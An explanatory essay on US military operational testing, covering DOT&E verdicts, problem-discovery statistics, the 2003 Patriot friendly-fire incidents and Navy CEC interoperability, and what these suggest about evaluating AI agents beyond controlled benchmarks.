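# What operational testing of military networks teaches about evaluating AI agents

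## Operational testing, systems of systems and AI agents

In an operational test, typical users carry out realistic missions with a new system, in realistic conditions and against a realistic opponent. The US armed forces run such tests on aircraft, ships and vehicles, and on the software and radio networks that connect them. Engineers have usually been testing a system for years before its operational test, yet the operational test regularly reveals problems that were missed or played down earlier. Developers of AI agents, which are language models that can take actions on a computer, face a related question about how far a good result in a controlled trial predicts what a system will do at work, among people and other systems.

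### Two kinds of test

Suppose an army buys a new hand-held radio. The contract requires clear speech at ten kilometres and twelve hours on one battery. Engineers set two radios ten kilometres apart on a test range and measure the signal. They also time how long a dozen batteries last. The radio meets both requirements. This is a developmental test, which the developer runs or commissions to check that a system meets its technical specifications, usually under controlled conditions.

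Then an infantry company takes a hundred of the same radios into the hills for three days. The soldiers' gloves knock the channel knob. In the first minute of an ambush, forty people try to speak on one channel. The batteries last seven hours because soldiers talk more than the engineers assumed. Somebody playing the enemy jams the frequency, and nobody remembers the drill for changing it. Every radio still meets its specification, but the radio fails its operational test because the company cannot use it to communicate.

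The Defense Science Board, a committee of outside advisers to the Secretary of Defense, matched the two kinds of test to two terms from systems engineering in its *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024). Developmental testing corresponds to verification, which means checking a system against its written requirements. Operational testing corresponds to validation, which means checking that the system does what people wanted it for. The board also explained how a system can pass developmental testing and fail operational testing without any engineering mistake. A program fixes its requirements early, and the final operational test may come years later, after the opponent has adapted, so a bad result can mean that the requirements are out of date.

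For aircraft, developmental and operational testing have traditionally been separate phases, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023). A design that fails developmental testing goes back to the engineers, and one that fails its operational test goes back to developmental testing. Official policy now favours more overlap. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), the instruction that governs these tests, tells testers to reuse developmental data where it fits and to introduce operational realism early, while a redesign is still affordable. It still requires dedicated operational tests.

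### Effective, suitable, survivable

Evaluators reach up to three verdicts on a network or other military system.

A system is operationally effective if it can accomplish its missions when the intended unit uses it in the intended conditions. The official definition concerns the unit equipped with the system, so a radar display that is accurate to the metre does not make the unit effective if the crew cannot read it in time to act.

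A system is operationally suitable if it is reliable, maintainable, usable and supportable enough to stay in service. The Department of Defense includes many practical matters under suitability, such as training, manuals, transport, safety and the number of people needed to keep the system running.

A system is survivable if it can keep performing its mission under attack, including cyberattack. Here the evaluators consider how easily an enemy can find and reach the system, how much damage follows, and how quickly the users can recover. (Weapons get a further verdict, on lethality, which has little bearing on networks.)

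A network would be effective but unsuitable if it delivered every message on time and still needed a contractor's engineer at each command post. The verdicts also affect one another, since a system that keeps breaking down will eventually fail at its mission.

The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) is the Pentagon's independent judge of these matters, and the abbreviation also refers to the director's office. The counts below come from DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) and cover the systems on which the office had enough evidence to reach a conclusion.

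| Verdict | Systems judged, fiscal 2025 | Yes | Partly | No | Yes, fiscal 2016–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 11 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 89 of 167 (53%) |
| Suitable | 13 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Survivable | 12 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 40 of 132 (30%) |

A dozen systems a year are too few to show a trend, but the nine-year figures are more reliable. Over that period, about half of the systems received a favourable verdict for effectiveness or suitability, and fewer than a third received one for survivability. DOT&E attributed the survivability shortfalls of 2025 mainly to weaknesses against cyberattack.

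### Who runs the tests and who judges them

Each military department has its own operational test agency, which plans and runs the tests and reports to the head of the service. The program manager, whose job is to get the system built and delivered, does not command the agency. This separation goes back to the early 1970s. In 1971, according to a National Academies history, Congress began requiring reports on operational test results, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense told the services to assign the testing to commands independent of both the developers and the eventual users.

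Congress created DOT&E in 1983, with the Senate voting 91 to 5 in favor. In a letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross trace that decision to a series of scandals over inadequate testing, such as those involving the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, which did badly in tests (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

Section 139 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* establishes the office's independence. The President appoints the Director from civilian life, with the Senate's consent and without regard to party, and must explain any removal to both houses of Congress. The Director is independent of the officials who buy weapons and may take views directly to the Secretary of Defense without anyone else's approval. The Director may advise on developmental testing but may not be responsible for it. The section defines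 an operational test as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" of whether equipment is effective and suitable for "typical military users".

Section 4171 of the same title of the U.S. Code contains the working rules for major programs:

- No operational test may start until the Director has approved the plan, including its funding, in writing.
- Employees of the company that makes the system may take part only in jobs that they would also do in combat.
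- Computer modelling or a review of design documents cannot, by itself, count as the required test.
- The Director reports on whether the test was adequate and whether it confirmed that the system is effective and suitable. Congress receives the same text as the Secretary.
- The program may not go beyond low-rate initial production, meaning the first small batches, until the initial operational test is complete and Congress has the report.

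These rules do not require the report to be favourable, so a Secretary of Defense can order full production of a system reported to be ineffective. The Department can also put a system into use before the report is finished, in which case the Director must deliver the report as soon as practicable afterwards. The Director can veto an inadequate test plan, but if the weapon itself is inadequate, the office can only make sure that the people deciding on it and the legislators funding it know how it performed.

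The Defense Department has called itself the Department of War since 2025, though older laws and test reports use the earlier name. DOT&E has also shrunk. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a reorganisation that would cut the office from 94 staff to 46, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Hegseth said a review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. Congress's auditors at GAO concluded in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 programs on its list. Some of the remaining staff told the auditors that they now covered kinds of warfare in which they had no expertise.

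The public record has also shrunk. Warren and Norcross wrote that by July 31, 2026, all of DOT&E's unclassified annual reports were no longer on its website, and *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported their demand for an explanation. Outsiders have learned much of what they know about how military networks perform in operational tests from those reports.

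### The usual order of tests

Test planners start from a mission profile, a written account of what users will ask of the system, how often, for how long and in what conditions. For the radio, it would have included how many minutes per hour a soldier actually talks. The planners then work through a series of stages, usually three for a large program.

Early on, in a limited user test, a modest number of troops try the system on representative missions. The system may still be a pre-production version. The Department of Defense classes this test as an operational assessment, meant to find shortfalls while the program manager can still correct them. For a major program, it cannot replace the next stage.

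The initial operational test is the main test and informs the decision on full production. The equipment must represent what the factory will deliver. Trained operators use it under realistic combat conditions, and the test must run end to end, including the other systems the new one depends on. Where cyberattack is a realistic threat, a red team (testers who play the attacker) tries to break in.

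Testers run a follow-on operational test after the system, its mission, or the threat has changed. They may also run one to confirm that earlier faults are gone. The Department expects more frequent follow-on tests for software and for systems that contain AI, for which it has separate guidance.

Programs do not always follow this sequence. After a poor result, a program may have to run a second limited user test or repeat the initial test. Some programs use a faster purchasing route, the "middle tier" of acquisition, which replaces parts of the sequence with an operational demonstration. DOT&E staff told GAO they were concerned that the services could use this route to avoid certain testing requirements.

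### Why testing the parts does not test the whole

A radio is a single product from a single program, but a modern air defence combines products from several. One company builds the radar, another the command post and a third the launcher, each under its own contract and update schedule. Together these form a system of systems, which is a set of separately built and managed systems that must work together to do a job none of them does alone. Such a set can have an emergent failure, which is caused by the interaction of parts that have each passed their own tests. Some invented but ordinary examples show how this happens.

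The first source of problems is the interfaces between systems. For example, one radar gives an aircraft's height above sea level and another gives its height above the ground, both correct by their own specifications. Over a plateau 1,000 metres above sea level, the command post receives two heights for the same aircraft, 1,000 metres apart, and may display two aircraft.

Shared capacity causes a different kind of problem. Suppose a radio channel carries 1,000 kilobits a second and each node (a vehicle or command post on the network) sends 20. A test with ten nodes uses a fifth of the channel, and everything works. Seventy nodes need 1,400 kilobits a second, more than the channel can carry, so messages queue and arrive late. Nodes that get no reply send again, which adds to the load. Repeating the ten-node test would never produce this failure, although multiplying the load per node by the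 number of nodes might have predicted it.

Timing can do similar damage even when no part is faulty. If the clocks of two radars differ by two seconds, their accurate measurements of an aircraft flying at 250 metres a second will disagree by half a kilometre.

Then there is the number of combinations. Among *n* nodes, each can pair with *n* − 1 others, and since this counts every pair twice, the number of pairs is

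*n*(*n* − 1)/2.

A network of 10 nodes has 45 pairs of nodes, and a network of 70 has 70 × 69 / 2 = 2,415, so seven times as many nodes make nearly 54 times as many pairs. At one hour per pair, in one set of conditions, testing every pair in the larger network would take about a hundred days around the clock. The same 70 nodes form 54,740 groups of three.

The formula is only a rough guide to the difficulty. If the seventy nodes are identical radios, most of the pairs are alike and a tester can check a sample. But two nodes that never exchange a message can still interfere by crowding the same channel, and the number of pairs doesn't account for a failure that occurs only when all seventy are busy at once. The practical solution is to assemble the whole system at realistic size and observe it doing real work. This is expensive, partly because someone has to borrow all the neighbouring systems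 from the programs that own them, and testers still see only a sample of the situations that could arise.

### AI agents and how developers score them

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so it can take actions as well as produce text. A person supplies a goal, such as fixing a fault in a program. The model produces a command, for example to open a file. Ordinary software executes the command and adds the result to the model's next input, and the model produces another command. The loop continues until the model signals that the job is done or the run reaches a limit on time or cost. Depending on the tools, the actions may include sending email, changing a database or spending money.

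A multi-agent system consists of several AI agents that exchange messages or act on the same environment. Two agents that edit the same file, for example, can undo each other's work even if they never exchange messages. If the agents, or the services they use, belong to different owners who update them separately, the multi-agent system is also a system of systems.

In 2026 developers still usually measure agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of automatically graded tasks. A coding task might consist of a software project with a known fault, a written description of the fault, and a set of checks the agent cannot see. For each run, the evaluator's software creates a fresh copy of the project in an isolated environment and starts the agent. When the agent stops, the software runs the hidden checks, records a pass or a fail, and deletes the environment. The score is the share of tasks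 passed. Often there is one agent, no other user and no opponent, though some evaluations include a simulated customer, a team of agents or hostile instructions planted in a document.

This design lets researchers repeat each other's tests and compare two models on exactly the same tasks. The fresh environment also keeps the statistics simple, because nothing left over from one run can affect the next. If an agent passes 60% of 500 independent tasks, the standard error of its score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or about 2.2 percentage points. Another agent that passes 70% is very probably better at tasks of that kind.

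A benchmark of this sort resembles a developmental test because it checks a defined ability against a fixed standard under conditions the evaluator controls. It usually leaves out what an operational test would add: ordinary users, neighbouring systems, the accumulated effects of earlier work, and somebody trying to make the system fail.

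## What operational tests find and what they miss

Operational tests can reveal emergent failures in a system of systems, which no test of a single part would show. But by DOT&E's count, most of the problems its testers met were ones the program already knew about. DOT&E began counting after Congress complained that programs kept running into problems in operational tests that they should have found, or fixed, much earlier. From 2011 the Director included a survey of these late problems in the office's annual report.

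### The count for fiscal 2016

DOT&E's *Problem Discovery Affecting OT&E* for fiscal 2016 covers 83 operational tests or test reports on 74 programs. DOT&E called a problem significant if it was bad enough to worsen the verdict on effectiveness, suitability or survivability. Fifty-eight of the 83 had at least one significant problem. In 30 of those 58, testers found one that nobody had known about before the operational test.

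Altogether there were 179 significant problems. The programs already knew about 130 of them, or 73%, though the survey's text rounds this to "approximately two-thirds". Of the 49 new ones, DOT&E judged that 35 should have come out in developmental testing, because finding them did not take an operational environment. That leaves

179 − 130 − 35 = 14

problems, about 8% of the total, that were both new and in need of an operational setting.

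The share of significant problems that were already known is still 70% (110 of 157) without the Littoral Combat Ship. This small warship, which comes in two versions, could have distorted the figures because 20 of its 22 significant problems were already known.

For nearly three quarters of the 2016 problems, somebody had already seen the fault before the operational test, and the program went ahead with the test anyway. For another fifth, the developer could have found the fault with a better test of its own. Sometimes, though, the parts pass the engineers' tests and the troops then discover that the whole system does not work.

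DOT&E sorted problems by when someone could have found them, and an emergent failure can turn up early, so the remaining 14 are not a count of emergent failures either. In 2013 the Navy planned to launch Mk 54 torpedoes from helicopters, using torpedo settings chosen for that test. According to the fiscal 2013 edition of DOT&E's *Problem Discovery Affecting OT&E*, the helicopter could not carry out those settings, and the published tactical guidance was wrong. The torpedo and aviation communities had each managed their own part. Aviators, testers and torpedo developers found the mismatch by talking to one another, and DOT&E listed it among the problems that developmental testing should have caught.

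A problem can also depend on realistic conditions even when only one system is involved. In developmental testing of the Navy's AN/SQQ-89A sonar, highly skilled users detected the test torpedoes effectively. In the operational test, with crews typical of the fleet, the sonar fell short of its performance measures. That shortfall would make it harder for a ship to evade a torpedo. The program office planned improvements for a later version.

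DOT&E found that the switch to realistic environments and users was the most common reason for a new discovery in 2016. Developers can put the same realism into their own tests, so this finding is consistent with the judgement that 35 of the 49 new problems could have been found without an operational test. For example, developmental testers had tried the daytime colour module of the helmet display for the CV-22 Osprey, a tilt-rotor aircraft, in only a few environments. The module made pilots less aware of their surroundings in bright sunlight and among bright city lights, and a developmental test in sunlight would have revealed this problem.

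The figure of 35 relies on hindsight. A test in sunlight seems obvious once testers know that sunlight causes the problem, but beforehand sunlight is one of dozens of conditions a developer might vary. So the share of problems that only an operational test would have found in practice is probably higher than 8%, but it would have to be several times higher to support the simple story.

### How known problems reach the test

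Sometimes the program has a fix but has not finished installing it. The Navy learned in developmental testing that antennas on its Standard Missile-6 were unreliable, but it could not repair every missile before the operational test. None of the missiles with the production fix showed the fault.

Some fixes fail. One Littoral Combat Ship lost its flow of navigation data during its operational test, a fault the program office thought it had fixed. The Navy had been working for some time on the unreliable machinery that launches and stops aircraft on the carrier *Gerald R. Ford*. The ship's planned wartime scenario includes four days of round-the-clock flying at 270 sorties a day. In the introduction to its fiscal 2016 report, DOT&E put the chance of completing those four days without a mission-stopping failure at under 7% for the catapult and under 0.0001% for the arresting gear.

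In the most interesting cases, the program knew about an issue but underrated it. The Missile Defense Agency made changes between two configurations of the Terminal High-Altitude Area Defense system (THAAD), which shoots down ballistic missiles, to deal with obsolescence. It concluded that the changes did not affect how the system worked, but its flight test of the full integrated system showed that they made it less suitable. This is nearly a textbook emergent failure, yet DOT&E used it to illustrate problems that were known before the test.

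DOT&E's *Problem Discovery Affecting OT&E* for fiscal 2015 describes similar cases. Contractor tests had shown faults in the Navy's Ship Self Defense System, but nobody gave the repairs high priority until an operational test showed that the faults could let an incoming cruise missile through. On the Littoral Combat Ship, developmental testers had recorded that a gun's electro-optical sensor tracked targets poorly. In the operational test, the poor tracking, inaccurate bearings and an awkward operator interface meant the crew had to assign an extra person to the sensor, and the ship still used excessive ammunition against a single target.

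A "known" problem can be anything from a fully understood defect to an oddity that somebody once wrote down, and DOT&E did not always classify problems consistently. In fiscal 2015 it said testers had previously seen cabin-pressure trouble on F/A-18 fighters with new defensive electronics and taken it for an isolated fault. A year later it described what appears to be the same trouble as an unknown problem that only operational aircraft could reveal. Perhaps it meant that the underlying hardware defect had been unknown.

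These cases suggest that much of the value of an operational test comes from measuring how badly a known fault hurts a mission. A program manager with a schedule to keep may sincerely believe that a fault is minor. During the test, an independent office watches a crew try to work around the fault, and it must then report what happened.

A test loses that value when its result is predictable. In March 2014 the Director recommended cancelling an operational evaluation of an interim version of the F-35 fighter, because it would confirm that the aircraft had limited military use and would delay the next version. The Pentagon's acquisition chief agreed. The Army ignored similar advice about a limited user test of its new air defence command system, and the results were as poor as DOT&E had predicted.

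The evidence suggests that delays come mostly from problems with the systems, although programs often blame testing. In a study of 115 delayed programs, DOT&E found that performance problems discovered in testing were the most common cause of delay. Difficulties in conducting the tests contributed to 26 of the delays, or 23%, and were never the only cause.

Reporting a problem does not get it fixed, either. DOT&E went back to the 45 programs that had shown significant problems in fiscal 2015 operational tests. A year later:

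- 6 had made all their fixes and verified them in an operational test;
- 21 had made some or all of their fixes, but testers had found new problems or seen old ones again;
- 10 had possibly made some fixes and were in further testing or planning it;
- 8 planned no fixes, or no test of any fixes within two years.

### Systems that meet the wrong requirement

Some problems never appear on a program's list because the system meets its specification. The Navy bought the P-8A Poseidon patrol aircraft largely to hunt submarines. Its key requirements covered reliability, radios, self-protection and the number of sonar buoys and torpedoes it could carry. DOT&E pointed out that none of them required the aircraft to find a submarine, and worked with the Navy's test agency to measure its ability to do so anyway.

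The Army had a similar experience with a set of sensors for infantry brigades. The key requirement for some was a picture in which a face was recognisable at a given distance. In a realistic test against a capable opponent, enemy soldiers easily spotted the large antennas that sent the pictures back. Many of the sensors met their requirements but were useless to soldiers, and the Army cancelled those parts of the program.

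A system can also miss key thresholds and still be judged effective. The Virginia-class submarine missed two of its key thresholds in its initial operational test, but DOT&E judged it effective and suitable because it did at least as well as the older Los Angeles class in every mission area.

Developmental testers could not have reported these results by being more careful, because their job was to check the written requirement. To catch such problems early, a developer also has to test against the mission, as DOT&E recommended to programs in 2013.

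### Do other years agree?

The fiscal 2014 edition of DOT&E's *Problem Discovery Affecting OT&E* counted programs and the two later editions counted tests, but the findings are broadly similar.

| | Fiscal 2014 | Fiscal 2015 | Fiscal 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs or tests | 48 programs | 75 tests | 83 tests |
| With significant problems | 33 (69%) | 48 (64%) | 58 (70%) |
| With new significant problems | 18 (38%) | 29 (39%) | 30 (36%) |
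| Problems already known | 42 of 69 (61%) | a majority | 130 of 179 (73%) |
| New, and not findable earlier | 11 of 69 (16%) | no figure | 14 of 179 (8%) |

The figures in the bottom row differ by a factor of two, perhaps partly because the 2014 problem count excludes cybersecurity and the 2016 count includes it. According to the 2014 testers, about half of the new effectiveness problems needed realistic conditions to be found. An operational setting therefore matters more for discovering that a system cannot do its mission than the 8% suggests, though in both years such discoveries were a small minority of everything the testers recorded.

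The 2013 figures do not fit in the table because DOT&E mixed completed tests with future ones. Of 44 programs with significant problems, 12 had problems that appeared only in operational testing, and 10 repeated a failure already seen in developmental testing. Another 6 had postponed the operational test to make repairs, and 16 still had time to make them. Programs with new problems slightly outnumbered those with repeated ones, unlike in the later years, but DOT&E considered most of the late discoveries "entirely avoidable".

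### Reading the verdicts

Testers count the problems they see, and the verdicts show how much those problems matter. The fiscal 2024 figures, from the previous year's DOT&E report, help show how much the verdicts vary from year to year.

| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2016–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 7 of 13 (54%) | 4 of 11 (36%) | 53% |
| Suitable | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 of 13 (23%) | 48% |
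| Survivable | 3 of 11 (27%) | 6 of 12 (50%) | 30% |
| Testing adequate | 18 of 28 (64%) | 16 of 26 (62%) | 66% |

In one year the share of suitable systems fell by more than half and the share of survivable ones nearly doubled. Chance could account for much of this. Suppose that each system has a 48% chance of a favourable suitability verdict, independently of the others. The probability of three or fewer among 13 is

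Σ C(13, *k*) × 0.48^*k* × 0.52^(13−*k*), for *k* = 0 to 3,

or about 6%. By the same method, four or fewer effective systems out of 11 would occur about one year in five, and six or more survivable systems out of 12 about one year in eight. The suitability result is mildly surprising, and with three verdicts to look at each year, one mild surprise is not much evidence that anything has changed.

The percentages are also weak evidence about military equipment in general, because they cover only the large programs that were far enough along to be judged in fiscal 2025. DOT&E oversees programs that are very expensive, interest Congress or the Pentagon's leaders, or supply a critical capability. Its list shrank from 265 systems in September 2024 to 173 a year later, as the office removed some and merged others. In fiscal 2025 it published 28 evaluations of individual systems. In ten of them it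 lacked the data for at least one of the three verdicts, mostly because the test was an early one, and in eight it had never planned to give all three.

DOT&E also judges whether the tests were adequate (last row of the table). In fiscal 2025 it considered the testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partly adequate in 6 and inadequate in 4. The faults included equipment that differed from what the troops would receive, missing operational tests before early fielding, poor simulations, and test ranges that did not allow realistic operations. Both in 2025 and over the longer period, this independent office had reservations about the test itself in about a third of cases.

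### Limits of time and scale

Even an adequate test is short. In its *FY 2015 Annual Report* (2016), DOT&E noted that 27% of programs in an annual review had operational tests shorter than their own reliability requirement. To see why this matters, take an invented radio that must run for 500 hours on average between failures. If failures arrive at a constant rate, the chance of none in *t* hours is

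e^(−*t*/*m*),

where *m* is the average time between failures. A radio that exactly meets the requirement has a 45% chance of getting through a 400-hour test without a failure. One that is only half as reliable still has a 20% chance. A clean test would therefore leave the evaluators unsure which radio they had.

Real requirements can be much harder to check. The Navy wanted the Littoral Combat Ship to have an 80% chance of completing a 720-hour mission without a failure that affected its core functions. Under the same assumption, that means an average of one such failure about every 3,200 hours, which is more than four months of continuous running. DOT&E called the requirement nearly impossible to test. It estimated the reliability of critical subsystems separately and combined the estimates with a statistical model.

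An average can also hide a failure that the test did capture. The Director described an extreme case in which a system succeeded every time in one set of conditions and never in another, and was rated 50% effective. A commander would need to know in which conditions the system succeeded and in which it failed.

Operational testers also have trouble reproducing the scale of a war, and the US Army's Patriot air defence system is a well-known example. A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and up to eight launchers. According to DOT&E's fiscal 2004 assessment, *Phased Array Tracking Radar Interception on Target (PATRIOT)/Medium Extended Air Defense System*, the newer version, PAC-3, was effective, suitable and survivable against a limited set of threats in its initial operational test. The test also revealed significant problems. Pentagon testers had already reported before fielding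 that the PAC-3 ground equipment had difficulty identifying, classifying and tracking targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Report Highlights Hurdles for Missile Defenses*.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. In a third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one. The system did well against its intended targets. A Defense Science Board task force (2005) found that Patriot units engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success.

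The task force could not establish the exact cause of each incident, and CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, later described the causes of the shootdowns as a complex mix of human and machine failures. The task force did identify several weaknesses, the first of which was in identifying friendly aircraft. These aircraft carried equipment meant to answer a coded radio signal from the ground, but this system, called Mode IV, performed very poorly. The task force wrote that this was "not exactly a surprise", because the same thing had happened in many training exercises. Its members were puzzled that the fault had never attracted enough support for a lasting repair. DOT&E would have counted this fault among the 130 if it had been one of the 2016 problems.

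Communications were weak as well. Patriot, airborne radar aircraft and Navy ships lacked many of the links needed to share what they saw, and had no means of matching one radar's tracks with another's. Planners had tended to assume that this sharing was routine. A battery's closest connection was to its battalion headquarters, and in some cases even that was poor. An Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) called for a way for air defence controllers to talk directly to aircraft. It added that Patriot officers had trained for 12 years mainly against ballistic missiles and had lost some of their skill at keeping track of everything else in the air.

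The system operated largely automatically, which suited a heavy missile attack, and its operators had learned to trust the software. But in Iraq they faced nine missiles among some 41,000 friendly flights. The task force recommended giving operators more control.

The coalition had about 60 Patriot batteries in the field. If each battery could have observed each of the 41,000 flights once, there were about 2.5 million chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy. Two shootdowns in 2.5 million is less than one in a million. Even at a rate of one in a million, testers who sent 1,000 friendly aircraft past a battery would have about a 0.1% chance of seeing the error. They would need about three million passes for a 95% chance.

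This arithmetic treats every encounter as equally dangerous, which is too pessimistic about testing. If crowding makes errors more likely, a test with several batteries and many aircraft could reveal the problem in far fewer passes. In *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, Theodore Postol, a physicist and weapons analyst at MIT, suggested one way this might happen. Two similar radars that track the same target in the same operating mode could generate a false missile target. Postol called this an informed guess, but if he was right, no test of a single battery could have shown the fault.

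The initial operational test covered only one battery at a time because the Army had only one simulator that could feed a battery artificial targets. After the war DOT&E concluded that the Army needed one or two more simulators to test at battalion level. It also wanted air defence tests to take place in joint and coalition exercises, with large numbers of different aircraft, sensors, command systems and weapons.

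## The Navy's shared radar picture: Cooperative Engagement Capability

The Patriot batteries in Iraq could not match one radar's tracks with another's. The US Navy had already built a network to do this, the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), which lets ships and aircraft pool their radar measurements and work from a single picture of the sky. In 1998, after combining CEC with new combat software on two cruisers, the Navy kept both ships home from a deployment.

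### How the network builds a track

A track is a computer's running estimate of an object's position and movement, based on repeated radar detections. Over an ordinary tactical data link, ships exchange finished tracks. CEC units exchange the measurements behind the tracks. Staff of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, where the idea originated in the early 1970s, described the process in *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* (1995):

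1. A ship's radar detects an aircraft and sends the unprocessed range, bearing and elevation to an onboard computer, the cooperative engagement processor.
2. A dedicated radio system passes the measurements to the other units, by relay if one of them is over the horizon. Atomic clocks keep the units synchronised to within microseconds.
3. Each processor converts the incoming measurements to its own ship's coordinates and corrects for misalignment between the radars.
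4. Each processor combines all the measurements of the aircraft into one composite track, in which the more accurate radars count for more. Every unit runs the same algorithms on the same data, so every unit should arrive at the same tracks, with the same numbers, without a central computer.
5. The ship's weapons can use the composite track as if it came from the ship's own radar. A cruiser can even fire a missile and guide it towards a target that its own radars never detect.

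As an invented example of step 4, suppose one radar measures range with a standard error of 100 metres and another with a standard error of 50. The usual statistical rule weights each measurement by one over the square of its error, so the better radar gets four times the weight. The combined error is

1/√(1/100² + 1/50²) ≈ 45 metres,

which is only slightly better than the second radar alone. The bigger gain is continuity. If a mountain hides the aircraft from one ship, measurements from another keep the track going.

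Pooling also spreads mistakes, such as the false tracks that radars sometimes create from reflections off waves or land. If each of ten ships creates three false tracks an hour, every crew on the network may see thirty an hour. The laboratory's engineers found that a rate one ship could tolerate was often too high for a network, and added more filtering.

### Agreeing on what a track is

The CEC processors use identical algorithms, but the ships carrying them have different combat systems, the software that manages a ship's tracks and fires its weapons. Cruisers and destroyers use Aegis. Aircraft carriers and some amphibious ships used the Advanced Combat Direction System (ACDS), and older frigates used even older systems. The Navy had introduced and upgraded these systems at different times (U.S. Naval Institute, 2001), and they ran different programs for identifying aircraft and managing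 tracks. For years, crews had coped partly by shouting warnings to one another across the consoles.

A combat system can receive reports of the same aircraft from its own radar, from CEC and from a tactical data link, and it has to match them to one object. Suppose one ship's program merges reports that are within 500 metres of each other, and another's merges reports within 1,000 metres. If two reports of a single aircraft are 700 metres apart, the first ship displays two aircraft, an error known as a dual track, and the second displays one. If there are actually two aircraft 700 metres apart, the first ship's display is correct and the second ship's is missing an aircraft.

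Either rule could be reasonable on a ship working alone, but when ships on a network use different rules, two captains discussing the same track number may mean different aircraft, possibly when one of them is about to fire.

### The cruisers that stayed home

Before 1998, tests of the separate systems had given mixed results. DOT&E's *Annual Report FY2001* (2002) includes a history of the CEC tests. After missile firings off Puerto Rico in fiscal 1994, DOT&E judged the network potentially effective and suitable, although the tests' realism was significantly limited. It reached the same verdict after another test in August 1997, but this time testers saw significant problems with software reliability and with interoperability across the battle group (an aircraft carrier and the ships that sail with it).

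DOT&E rated the first two groups of Aegis destroyers, which ran earlier versions of the software, effective and suitable. But 1997 testing of ACDS Block 1, the new version of the carriers' software, revealed deficiencies that delayed its operational evaluation. According to DOT&E's *Advanced Combat Direction System (ACDS) Block I*, the software was neither effective nor suitable when the evaluation took place in February 1998. A year later, operators still had to take too many steps to engage a target, and their consoles still locked up.

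In early 1998 the Navy tried CEC at sea with the latest Aegis software and ran into interoperability problems involving CEC, Aegis, ACDS Block 1 and the processor that handled the tactical data links. DOT&E listed these four systems but did not describe what the crews saw on their screens.

In Route Fifty's *Bringing high tech to the seas proves a tough challenge* (1998), Richard Price, a naval analyst at GAO, said the Navy had spent $10 million upgrading the computers on the cruisers *Hue City* and *Vicksburg*, but the computers did not work together properly and the ships had a limited ability to launch weapons. Price blamed the mixture of old and new systems, each with its own programs and databases from different vendors. "There's no such thing as plug and play," he said. GAO recommended that Congress cut $47.3 million from the program's funding for fiscal 1999.

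The Navy froze the CEC software and slowed the program so that Aegis and ACDS could catch up. It moved the operational evaluation from fiscal 1998 to fiscal 2000, but the evaluation did not take place until the spring of 2001.

One of the four systems had failed a test of its own, and testers had reported interoperability trouble months earlier, so this was not a purely emergent failure. It looks more like the known but underrated problems that DOT&E later counted. The neglect also had an organisational cause. Tom Pendergraft, an official in the Navy office responsible for the technology of surface ships, told the U.S. Naval Institute that interoperability had long been a general theme of development but usually not a specific requirement for any one program. A manager could therefore meet every requirement and still deliver software that did not work with other systems.

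### A battle group in the laboratory

In August 1998 the head of the Navy ordered every battle group to obtain a certificate of interoperability before deploying. Testing whole groups at sea would have been slow and expensive, and would have come after the software was already installed on the ships. The Navy's laboratories had working copies of the ships' combat systems, so engineers connected these copies over leased telephone lines to form the Distributed Engineering Plant. There, a copy of a cruiser's software in Virginia could exchange tracks with one of a carrier's software in California.

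The U.S. Naval Institute (1999) described the first trials, in which eight sites spent six weeks early in 1999 simulating the *John F. Kennedy* battle group. They ran several versions of Aegis, two of ACDS and the frigates' older system, with simulated data links between them. The test for the *Dwight D. Eisenhower* group that summer added two more laboratories and CEC.

By the spring of 2001, nine more battle groups had been through the process. Officials told the U.S. Naval Institute that the tests had exposed mismatches between the systems and procedures for identifying friendly aircraft, and between data links and the equipment that controlled them. Some algorithms worked only with particular versions of other software. The next step was "root-cause" testing of the elements that repeatedly caused problems.

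The Navy kept laboratory testing manageable by covering only the combination of system versions that a particular battle group was about to take to sea. If a group depends on four systems, each of which exists in three versions, there are 3⁴ = 81 possible combinations, and a new version of one system adds another 27. The total is higher still if two ships in the group run different versions of the same system. The Navy began preparing each group 30 months before deployment, which left some time for repairs.

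A result of this kind applies only until someone installs an upgrade. The Navy planned cheaper "difference" tests for three battle groups in 2001, limited to new or modified elements. This is a sensible way to save money, but a change in one program can disrupt another that hasn't changed. A difference test can catch this only if the unchanged systems run alongside the changed one.

Finding faults also proved easier than arranging to fix them. Pendergraft said the Navy still had to decide on a process for fixing what the tests revealed. The Navy's spending plan for fiscal 2002 included no money for the effort. With support from fleet commanders, the office recovered enough money to continue at a minimal level, for air defence only.

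### What the laboratories could not reproduce

The simulated ships exchanged data by cable, so the radio links never faded and layers of air never bent a radar beam. Navy officials considered this an advantage, because such effects make the results of tests at sea harder to interpret. Removing them does help testers trace a fault to a line of code, but it makes the tests less useful for predicting whether ships will share a picture in bad conditions. The laboratories also had to show that their simulated links behaved like the real ones, which Greg Monteith, the project's technical coordinator, told the U.S. Naval Institute remained a critical requirement.

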